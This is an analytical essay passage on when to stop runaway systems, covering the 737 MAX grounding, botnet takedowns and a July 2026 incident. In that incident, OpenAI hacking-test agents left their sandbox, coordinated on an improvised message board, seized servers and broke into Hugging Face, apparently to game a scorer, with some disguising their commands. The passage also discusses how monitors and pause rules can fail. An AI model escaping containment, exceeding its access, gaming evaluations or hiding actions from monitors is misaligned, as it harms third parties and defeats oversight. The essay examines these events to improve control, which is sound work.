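These conclusions are compatible because most of the forecast crashes lay far in the future, when many more aircraft would be flying. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes is about one for every 10,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 350 aircraft flying from December to July would add up to roughly 200 such years. By this rough calculation, which is not the FAA's, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2 per cent.

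That figure depends almost entirely on how many crews would fail:

| Crews that fail | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 2% |
| 1 in 10 | About 20% |
| 1 in 2 | About 65% |

Peter DeFazio, the committee's Democratic chair, pointed out that crews had recovered from only one of the two known MCAS misfires by the time of the first crash. The other misfire had occurred on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before. If crews failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one failure in two misfires was about 2 per cent. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, and other crews may have recovered from misfires that nobody reported. The Lion Air pilots also had no directive to help them, though the directive would have had to help a great deal for a 99 per cent success rate to be realistic.

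Boeing recorded its simulator result in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company had shared it with the FAA. The FAA had little data of its own. Years later, according to the Australian outlet 2LT, the US transport department's inspector general found that the agency still lacked measurements of how pilots react to unusual situations. The National Academy of Sciences also criticised the training and expertise behind the FAA's risk method, as Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* describes.

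The expected repair date of July 2019 was also wrong. The final fix came 16 months later, though by then the FAA was demanding much more than Boeing had first planned. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the fault, bringing the fleet to 387.

### The regulator's defence and its critics

Dickson said the FAA had used the forecast to decide how quickly Boeing must fix MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. This explains why nobody treated the 15 crashes as a prediction for the next few months. Boeing said that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. That agreement does not show that the assumption about pilots was sound, because two analyses that share an assumption can both be wrong.

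Dickson also told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. In written answers afterwards, he acknowledged that the agency had known a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down. He had a better argument in other crashes, such as TWA flight 800 and Air France flight 447, after which regulators left the aircraft type in service because they lacked data. One crash is often weak evidence about a whole fleet, but the FAA had already identified a fault that every MAX shared.

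Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, defended the reliance on crews. "Pilots are part of the system," he told the committee's investigators, "and we rely on the pilots to do certain things." Every airliner depends on its pilots to handle some failures, but under the directive they had to make up for a known design fault within seconds, amid several misleading warnings.

The investigators accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with the public's safety. DeFazio said he knew of no other airliner that the FAA had allowed to keep flying with such a forecast. He contrasted it with the usual standard for catastrophic failures, a probability of one in a billion. Democratic staff wrote the report, while Graves, speaking for the Republicans, put more weight on poor pilot training abroad. Better training might well have saved the Ethiopian flight, but the FAA could not assume that every airline flying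 the MAX provided it.

Bahrami told investigators he was not familiar with the details of the forecast, and the FAA would not tell the committee which of its leaders were. He had therefore apparently called the crash a "one-off" without knowing that his own engineers expected more crashes.

The FAA could also have done more than rely on a written procedure without grounding the whole fleet. It could have held back new aircraft until Boeing fixed them, or required simulator practice in recognising when MCAS was wrongly pushing the nose down. Either would have cost much less than a full grounding. Simulator practice would also have shown whether close to 99 in 100 crews could cope.

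### Three days in March

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. Regulators in China and Europe had already grounded it, and Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* describes the FAA as the last authority in the world to do so.

At first the FAA had only partial tracking data on the Ethiopian flight. It received better satellite data on 11 March, and its staff worked on the data until the early hours of 13 March. That day, wreckage showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS, and the flight path resembled that of the Lion Air flight. The FAA grounded the fleet the same day.

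Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner because the two crashes looked alike. Airlinerwatch (2023), citing the inspector general's later review, reports that one engineer drafted an analysis putting the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but he lacked detailed flight data and did not finish it. Flying interprets the review as showing that senior officials overruled their engineers, while AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* interprets it as showing that the officials were waiting for better data. In either case, the officials required proof of a common cause before grounding the plane.

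That standard was probably too high. Two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months, and the FAA already knew of a fault that could explain both. By the break-even rule, a stop that does little harm is worth ordering even when the danger is far from certain, and the FAA could have lifted the grounding within days if the data had pointed to another cause. No MAX crashed during the three days, but the officials could not have known that in advance.

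According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process, which deliberately leaves much to engineers' judgement. In Perez's terms, the FAA had not decided in advance what evidence would justify a stop.

### What Boeing had to show before the MAX flew again

The FAA made the return to service depend on a list of changes rather than a date. The main ones were to the software.

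| Original fault | Required change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | It compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| It could push repeatedly | It pushes only once each time the sensors detect a high angle |
| The pushes could overpower the pilots | It stops while the control column can still hold the nose up |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | The flight computers check each other's commands and shut down wrong ones |
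| The sensor warning did not work on some aircraft | It works on all of them |

Boeing's first plan dealt mainly with when MCAS switched on and reset. A quick fix of that kind would have missed the dangerous computer fault, which was discovered only because Boeing and the FAA went on to review the whole system during the grounding.

The FAA also abandoned the assumption behind its December forecast. It now required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Pilots still needed to know what to do, so Boeing added or revised eight procedures. The Washington Times (2020) reports that pilots also had to train in simulators.

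More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review. A separate board of experts who had not helped approve the original aircraft examined the changes, and regulators in other countries made their own assessments. The FAA let the aircraft return while the Ethiopian accident inquiry was still under way, just as it had let the Boeing 787 return in 2013 before investigators had finished.

The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, during the review, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. This was a serious lapse because the FAA had misjudged pilots' reactions before. It did less damage than it might have because the new design no longer relied on quick reactions.

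The FAA lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020, but airlines had to install the software, test both sensors on every aircraft and train their pilots before returning the aircraft to service. The FAA also had to approve each US airline's training programme and certify new aircraft one by one, according to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020). Boeing had about 450 finished aircraft waiting for delivery, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020).

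The grounding lasted 20 months, the longest of any jetliner in American history (Levin, 2020, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again, shares soar*). 2LT puts the cost to Boeing at more than $20 billion, or about $1 billion a month, and airlines also lost money. Grounding the MAX in November 2018 would have added at most four months, which at that rate would have cost Boeing about $4 billion. The figure would probably have been lower, because the fleet was smaller then and starting the full review earlier might have ended the grounding sooner.

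## Botnets that researchers could have disabled and chose not to

In April 2008 two security researchers found a way to delete a criminal program from thousands of strangers' computers, but their employer decided not to use it. The researchers were sure the program was harmful, but it was much less clear that they had any right to alter the computers. This differed from the 737 MAX case, in which the FAA had clear authority to ground the plane but doubted the evidence.

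The program belonged to a botnet, a large group of infected computers that criminals control remotely without the owners' knowledge. Each computer runs a program called a bot, which regularly contacts a control server for instructions to do things like send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic until it fails. The criminals intend this activity but the computers' owners do not, so for the owners a botnet is a runaway system.

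Anyone who takes over a botnet's control server, or redirects its bots to a different server, can cut the bots off from the criminals without sending any orders. Security researchers call this sinkholing, and it changes nothing on the infected computers. The new controller can also order the bots to stop running or delete themselves, but that alters other people's computers.

### Kraken and the life-support objection

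Cody Pierce and Pedram Amini, researchers at the security company TippingPoint, studied Kraken, a botnet that mainly sent spam and was said to include 400,000 computers. According to SC Media's *Major botnet infiltrated*, they wanted to find out whether anyone could infiltrate such a network and shut it down. They got some of the bots to contact their own server, which received more than 1.8 million requests in seven days. The requests came from over 65,000 internet addresses, according to *Good versus Evil?*, a blog post by the British internet provider Plusnet. Nobody knew how many computers that represented. Counts of infected computers were unreliable at the time, and Virus Bulletin's *'Kraken' monster botnet causing controversy* (2008) notes that estimates for Storm, another botnet, ranged from tens of thousands to several million.

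Pierce told eWeek that it would have taken "one more click of a button" to cut the infected computers off from the criminals. He and Amini wanted the industry to consider such disconnections. Pierce compared an infected computer to someone driving wildly down a street and endangering everyone else, and said people should not look away.

David Endler, TippingPoint's director of security research, disagreed. He said the company could not know what it was modifying, and asked what would happen if one of the computers was running somebody's life support. He also said seeing a burglar break a window gives nobody the right to break another and climb in after him. Andrew Hay, who worked for another security company, thought it wrong to send any command, even a helpful one, to a computer without the owner's knowledge and approval. TippingPoint left the computers alone, partly because it feared liability.

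The life-support objection also came up on the forum Slashdot, in a discussion that began with Anonymous Stallion's *Kraken Infiltration Revives "Friendly Worm" Debate* (2008). One commenter argued that a vital computer with a bot on it was already compromised, so someone might as well try to clean it. Another added that the botnet itself could crash a hospital's computers. But as a third commenter replied, criminals have a reason to keep the computers working, because a crash may lead the owner to find the bot. Someone deleting bots has no such incentive, and a mistake in the deletion command could affect every computer at about the same time.

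Other Slashdot commenters doubted that anyone would connect a heart monitor to the internet. Later evidence suggests that hospitals did at least have many infected computers. When the FBI took over a botnet called Coreflood in 2011, it found infections at about 20 hospital or health-care companies, one of which had 2,000 infected computers out of 14,000. Endler's worry was not absurd, though nothing indicates that any of these computers was keeping a patient alive.

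TippingPoint would certainly have taken the blame if its command had crashed a hospital computer, but nobody was likely to sue it over the spam Kraken kept sending. Many people also think causing harm is worse than allowing it. Both considerations favour doing nothing, even when that leads to more harm overall.

Deleting the bots also risked interfering with other people's work. *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets* raises the question of how such a clean-up would affect the police and other researchers, who may be watching the same botnet to identify the criminals. But the chance to act might not last. A Slashdot commenter complained that by publishing its findings without acting on them, TippingPoint had told Kraken's owners what to fix.

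Plusnet found a handful of its own customers among the infected addresses and told them. This needed no special authority and put nobody's computer at risk. But notifying customers is slow, and it works only if the provider makes the effort and the customer knows what to do next.

Researchers at the universities of Bonn and Aachen later had software that could in theory have quickly eliminated the Storm botnet, but using it would probably have been illegal, according to Slashdot's *Storm Worm Botnet "Cracked Wide Open"*.

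### Welchia, the worm that removed a worm

Somebody had already tried cleaning strangers' computers without asking. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster, a program that copied itself from computer to computer without anyone's help, spread through a weakness in Microsoft Windows. A week later another worm, Welchia, got in through the same weakness. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix, restarted the computer and searched for other computers to infect.

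That search caused most of the damage, because thousands of copies of Welchia sent out so many test messages that they overloaded networks. Air Canada's check-in desks slowed down, the US Navy and Marine Corps lost much of their internal network, and the State Department's system for checking visa applicants failed for several hours. Welchia also infected cash machines at two banks. Its author had set it to delete itself at the start of 2004, more than four months after its release, and had no way to recall it sooner.

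Welchia supports Endler's general point that people who modify unknown computers cannot foresee all the effects, but it is weaker evidence about Kraken. As Anonymous Stallion pointed out, TippingPoint would have used a server, which it could turn off, and not a worm. The removal command would have gone only to computers that already had the bot and had contacted the server for instructions. It could not have spread or flooded a network with searches. TippingPoint could also have tried it on a few dozen computers and waited for complaints, though the command could still have crashed an important computer.

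### Coreflood and the court order

The Coreflood botnet had been stealing passwords and bank details for nearly a decade when the U.S. government acted against it in April 2011. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, it had infected more than two million computers. The authorities seized five control servers and 29 domain names that the bots used to find them. Removing the servers alone would have left Coreflood running and collecting information on each infected computer, so a federal court let the government run a substitute server that sent the bots a command to stop.

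The order covered only computers in the United States, let owners opt out, and barred the government from looking at anything stored on a computer. The stop was temporary, because Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted and had to receive the command again. If the command had caused trouble, the government could have stopped sending it.

Deleting Coreflood was harder to reverse, and the government deleted it only with the owner's written consent. FBI tests suggested that deletion did not affect the user's files, according to iTnews' *FBI details difficulties defanging Coreflood botnet*. The government still warned that deletion might have unexpected effects, Digital Trends reports. By June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 consenting organisations, and none had reported a problem (Krebs on Security, 2011).

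This is encouraging, but it does not fully resolve the life-support objection. If each command went to a different computer and none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, deleting a bot from 400,000 computers would damage about 60 of them. There is a very small chance that one of those 60 was keeping somebody alive. The 24 organisations had also agreed beforehand and could have staff ready, which most home users could not.

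The stop commands may have achieved less than the headline figures suggest. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that within ten days the Coreflood botnet had shrunk by nearly 90 per cent in the United States, measured by how often bots requested commands. It also shrank by more than 75 per cent abroad, where no computer received a stop command. Most of the decline therefore probably had a cause common to both groups, most likely the seizure of the servers, which prevented Coreflood from updating itself and gave antivirus companies time to catch up. The FBI had also warned more of the American victims, so the stop commands may not explain even the difference between the two declines.

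They did help owners in the meantime. The hospital network with 2,000 infected computers could investigate and repair the damage without also rushing to stop the loss of data. In June the FBI asked to shut down the substitute server because monitoring it took too much work. Coreflood would then start running again on any computer still infected, and the FBI relied on its control of the domain names to keep the criminals away.

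The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for online privacy, also objected to the court's order. According to Krebs on Security, it called the government's move "an extremely sketchy action to take". Its technology director, Chris Palmer, told The Christian Science Monitor (*FBI set to kill secret-stealing Russian 'botnet.' Is your computer infected?*) that he worried about damage to people's computers and hoped the government would not extend the practice beyond its "noble goal".

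### Emotet and PlugX

Emotet was a botnet that criminals rented out for installing other malware, including ransomware. In January 2021 police in eight countries took over its servers and replaced the criminals' next update with a file made by the German police. Infected computers all over the world downloaded the file, which immediately cut them off from the criminals and deleted Emotet three months later, on 25 April. The delay probably gave owners time to find other malware that Emotet had installed, which the police file did not remove. By November criminals had begun to rebuild the botnet.

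PlugX is spying software that hackers working for the Chinese government put on computers in many countries. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia spent seven dollars to take over an abandoned control address, and soon received requests from up to 100,000 internet addresses a day. Like TippingPoint, Sekoia could have ordered the software to delete itself and did not. But it offered the method to national authorities, so that each could decide what to do about computers in its own country. French police and the FBI accepted. The FBI tested the deletion command, obtained nine warrants from an American court, and announced in January 2025 that it had deleted PlugX from 4,258 computers.

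| Operation | Computers | Effect | Owners' consent | Side effects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood stop, 2011 | Hundreds of thousands, US only | Bot stops until the next restart | Not required, but owners could opt out | None in the court filing |
| Coreflood removal, 2011 | About 19,000 commands, US only | Bot deleted | Given in writing | None |
| Emotet, 2021 | Over 1.6 million infected in the preceding months, worldwide | Bot cut off, then deleted | Not sought | No widespread damage |
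| PlugX, 2024–25 | 4,258, US only | Spyware deleted | Not sought, but internet providers told owners afterwards | None |

In 2011 the FBI would not delete a bot without the owner's signed consent. By 2024 it needed only a warrant. The good record of earlier operations makes this change easier to defend, but that record depends heavily on what owners noticed and reported, and someone whose computer crashes once may well blame Windows rather than the deletion. Owners who learn of the deletion only afterwards also cannot warn the FBI that a computer is doing something critical, which was the most useful thing that asking them could reveal.

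### A stop that touched nobody's computer

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments, which supports the Slashdot commenters' point that malware itself can disrupt a hospital.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed that the WannaCry worm tried to contact a domain name that nobody owned. He registered it for about ten dollars, as he often did to track malware. The worm was designed to quit if that domain answered, so new copies now quit before locking any files, though files already locked stayed locked. Hutchins did not need anyone's consent, because he had not altered anyone's computer and anyone may register an unused name.

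Marcus Hutchins did not know what would happen when he registered the domain name that stopped the WannaCry ransomware. A colleague misread the code, and Hutchins briefly feared that the registration had caused WannaCry to lock people's files. Registering the domain raised no question of consent, but it could still have done harm.

Sinkholing a botnet likewise leaves owners' computers unchanged. Researchers sinkholed the Kelihos.B botnet in 2012, and The Honeynet Project's *FAQ on Kelihos.B/Hlux.B sinkholing* (2012) says that this prevented further theft of passwords and let them measure how fast owners removed the bot. But the bots remain on the computers, and criminals may regain control of them. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* reports that the operator of the Mariposa botnet did so after a takedown, then used more than a million computers to attack the website of a company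 that had taken part. The legal position is not entirely settled either. In a later case against Kelihos, the U.S. Department of Justice asked for a search warrant "in an abundance of caution", in case a court treated its technical measures as a search of the victims' computers.

### Harm and authority

Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich (2011), in *Building an Active Computer Security Ethics Community*, ask whether good results can justify taking over a botnet, or whether nobody should ever control computers they do not own. Endler's life-support objection is about results. Researchers can answer much of it with tests, small trials and a command they can withdraw, and operations since 2011 suggest that careful removal rarely does damage. Hay's objection and Endler's broken-window objection are about authority, so testing cannot answer them. They would apply even to a command that had never failed.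 Only the owner can consent, although a court can allow the command without the owner's consent.

TippingPoint feared liability because it would have had to pay for any damage caused by a command to disable the botnet, and it had no right to take that risk. A warrant would have removed much of that fear without making the command any safer. The Welchia worm would have overloaded the same networks even if a judge had approved it.

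A serious risk of harm can justify leaving a botnet running even when researchers have the authority to stop it, but if they only lack authority, they have reason to find someone who has it, as Sekoia did. That was harder in 2008, because American courts had not yet approved anything like the Coreflood order. TippingPoint was probably right not to delete Kraken on its own authority, but the life-support objection alone was a better reason for a cautious trial than for leaving every computer infected.

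## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to stop the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents were its own. An agent is a copy of an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands on a computer. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave in similar ways more than six weeks before the break-in, but they did not recognise the attackers as OpenAI's agents until a week after the break-in ended.

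Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym exercises to measure how well its models could hack, and had left off some of the safeguards it includes for customers. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
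|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to an investigation, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take an internal server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's internal systems |
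| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A third alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits this publicly |

### Seven hundred attackers

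Two researchers from METR, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board they had improvised on an internal server, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of these ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

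Many of the exercises were probably impossible. There were 898, of which 198 have never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. Hugging Face believes they broke in to steal the solutions, while METR thinks they did it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers within hours of setting up the board, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It didn't, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

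The agents ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking exercises. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions and begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's computers.

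At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but nobody has identified it, and no one is known to have ordered it. The attack continued. Hugging Face recovered records of 7,677 actions from 11 July and 3,892 from the 12th, and early on the 13th the remaining agents copied its source code. Halting most of a group of agents may achieve little if the others have the same passwords and notes.

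### An alarm at one company and the switch at another

Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the intrusion as it happened. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the signals did not raise the severity of the alerts as they should have, and nobody connected them in time. The agents had almost 58 hours between first extracting data and their last action. The attack was busiest on Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

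Once its staff understood what was happening, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to lock the agents out of a customer's account they were using as a base, and it went to the police. Hugging Face could not stop the agents themselves and did not know who was running them.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack code. Its staff then switched to a model they could run on their own computers. The block was in effect a false alarm, since the requests came from the victim of the attack. A victim without a second model ready would have lost more time.

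OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know they were attacking anyone. Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked by autonomous agents that seemed to run on security-research software. OpenAI read the announcement and got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had discovered that agents in its hacking tests had taken over one of its servers. That was probably enough reason to check its records, but OpenAI says it had no indication of a link even on 19 July.

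The alert that day concerned a separate attack by OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the intruder had stolen them. OpenAI told Hugging Face quickly once it knew, but it found out partly by luck. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI could have taken much longer to discover the attack on Hugging Face.

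### Three warnings and a restart

The first warning came around 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On the same day, agents in an unrelated training run used strangers' exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say what the team did in response, or whether it knew that Hugging Face accounts were involved.

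This warning was especially valuable because it came before OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison (2026), draws on a talk by OpenAI and dates the start of training for this new, "highly persistent" model to 11 June. The model trained with access to the same server, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of its models' efforts to get round restrictions. Fixing the problem in late May might have prevented the model from learning some of this behaviour, which OpenAI could not easily undo by July, even though it could stop the agents.

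On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test need not stop, much as the engineer at Nantes had decided to leave his smoking locomotive alone. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, but they may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test.

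The test served no customers, so pausing it would mainly have delayed some results. Agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found.

OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. The attackers came from these new runs, so stopping earlier, on 27 June, would not have been enough if OpenAI had then restarted on the same terms. OpenAI had repaired the server without finding out why its agents kept trying to escape or whether they would find another way out. Responders had identified the agents' message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how important the messages were. In Perez's terms, the people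 with the relevant knowledge had too little influence on the decision to restart.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hindsight is a fair excuse for the May warning, which may have looked like a minor breach of the rules, but a weaker one for the restart, because OpenAI knew by then that its agents had seized a server.

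### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI now uses other AI models to monitor its agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI claims that if this system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This claim is plausible, because the agents made little effort to hide their plans in their reasoning. When one found the board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The attack also took days to develop, so a monitor had many chances to detect it. But OpenAI gives no test results with the claim, and it improved its searches for such behaviour after learning what the agents had done, so a monitor that can detect a repeat of this incident may still miss a different one.

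The METR and Redwood researchers did not check the claim. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and their remit did not cover the company's investigation or planned remedies. Even the agents' behaviour was hard to study. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, they found an agent disguising the command it was running. These were small experiments, and OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs used by its monitors. An outside test should still examine whether tampering can affect those logs, because the monitors depend on their accuracy.

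A day's warning might also have come too late for others, including Modal's customer. Agents were already running commands in that customer's account by 08:30 on 9 July. A page sent exactly a day before the Hugging Face break-in would have arrived 20 hours after that. OpenAI says the system would have caught the "initial relevant activity", so the page might well have come earlier, but OpenAI does not give a time.

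Paging someone would also have helped only if that person had acted. The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, reached people who could have stopped the test, but they let it run.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI's new rule is meant to fix this. The company's monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to investigate. If they cannot show conclusively by then that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

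On 27 June the test would continue unless someone decided that it had to stop, whereas under the new rule it must stop unless someone shows that it can safely continue. When the evidence is clear, responders will stop a real attack and dismiss an obvious false alarm under either rule. The change matters when they are unsure, because an unresolved alarm should now stop the agents instead of leaving them running.

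Suppose OpenAI receives 100 alarms. Staff quickly dismiss 70 as false and confirm five as real, but cannot decide about the other 25, two of which are real. Under the old approach, they might stop only the five confirmed activities and miss two real problems. The new rule has them pause all 30 activities they have not dismissed, including 23 that are harmless. For internal tests, catching two more runaway systems is probably worth 23 short interruptions. Pausing a large training run costs more because it leaves expensive computers idle.

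The reversal is most useful for unfamiliar behaviour, which people find hardest to classify in half an hour. Nobody at OpenAI had seen hundreds of agents cooperate on an attack, so requiring someone to recognise one before acting would probably have delayed the response too long. Under the new rule, researchers who want their experiment to continue must find evidence that it is safe, whereas before, anyone who was worried had to make the case for stopping it. The FAA put the burden on those who wanted to intervene when it waited for proof of a common cause before grounding the 737 MAX.

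One weakness is that "false" is ambiguous. The alarm of 27 June was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, but a responder could have called it false because hacking agents might be expected to do that. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to cross a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. A strict list would leave responders less room to explain such behaviour away. Staff could also come under pressure to dismiss alarms too readily if needless pauses are frequent, and the word "conclusively" will protect against this only if someone reviews their decisions.

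The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, so the rule would have required staff to pause the tests by 12:33 unless they could explain the alert. They began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five hours after that deadline. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of OpenAI's machines. A pause at 12:33 would have prevented both if it had covered every agent involved.

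OpenAI's agents keep running while staff investigate, unlike a British reactor during the 30 minutes its operators have. At the average pace recorded on 11 July, the agents would carry out about 160 actions in half an hour, or about 320 if the notification also took its full 30 minutes. This delay is tolerable for an attack that develops over days, but it would be much too long for a system like Knight Capital's router, which lost over $300 million in an average half hour. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would be safer wherever a pause does little harm.

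### From expected pauses to automatic ones

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the activity as "immediately halted" when the 30 minutes run out. OpenAI's technical report only says that the teams are "expected to pause" it. The trigger is fixed in advance, but a person still has to act on it, so the rule is not a complete pre-committed stop. OpenAI was also still working out in August who had the right to decide on pauses, isolation and restarts.

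OpenAI is developing a fallback that would automatically end a test if the people paged do not respond within a short time. This resembles a dead-man's switch, except that it waits for a signal from the supervisors. It would help if a responder is asleep or overwhelmed, but not if one answers promptly and wrongly lets the agents continue. For training runs, OpenAI also plans to set levels of misbehaviour that require immediate containment, correction during training, or correction before the next run.

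OpenAI already stops some of its customers' agents automatically. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, its software can halt a conversation when it detects a possible problem, without first confirming that anything is wrong. OpenAI warns customers that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. A mistaken halt interrupts a single conversation, which helps explain why OpenAI accepts automatic halts more readily there than in a costly experiment. But most tests of hacking ability are more like these conversations than like costly experiments. They can usually be restarted later, and an agent that escapes from one may seriously harm strangers.

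### Turning the models off, and on again

OpenAI took ten days to complete the shutdown after deciding to stop. It started ending the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model and related models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still getting a little use. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which should make stops faster and more complete.

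As at Nantes, switching off was not enough to reach a safe state, because stopping the agents did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code from the earlier attacks and used them to regain control of the server. In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages.

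OpenAI now also decides separately whether to restart each piece of work, and requires a restricted environment, network limits, monitoring and review before a model can run again. ExploitGym stayed off, and even the less risky hacking tests got no automatic clearance. This is a clear improvement on 7 July, when repairing the known weaknesses was enough. The new conditions put the burden on whoever wants to restart a model, as the thirty-minute rule does for keeping one running.

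The main remaining weakness is that OpenAI judges whether it has met its own conditions. It has an internal safety group and a board committee to review them, but neither is an outside regulator. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents and assess whether a developer's planned remedies would work. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* went further and asked for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary.

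METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Making every restart wait that long would be excessive. Regulators let the 737 MAX fly again before the accident inquiry ended, but only after examining its repairs. A shorter outside review, limited to whether the new monitoring and isolation are effective, would give similar protection without keeping every model off for months.

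## Government power to switch off an AI model

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. When agents attacked Hugging Face a month later, OpenAI itself decided when to stop them and when to restart its tests.

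No American law dealt with switching off a dangerous AI model, so the government used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. Members of Congress and California's governor have since proposed laws written specifically for switching off dangerous models.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer networks. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that might help a hacker.

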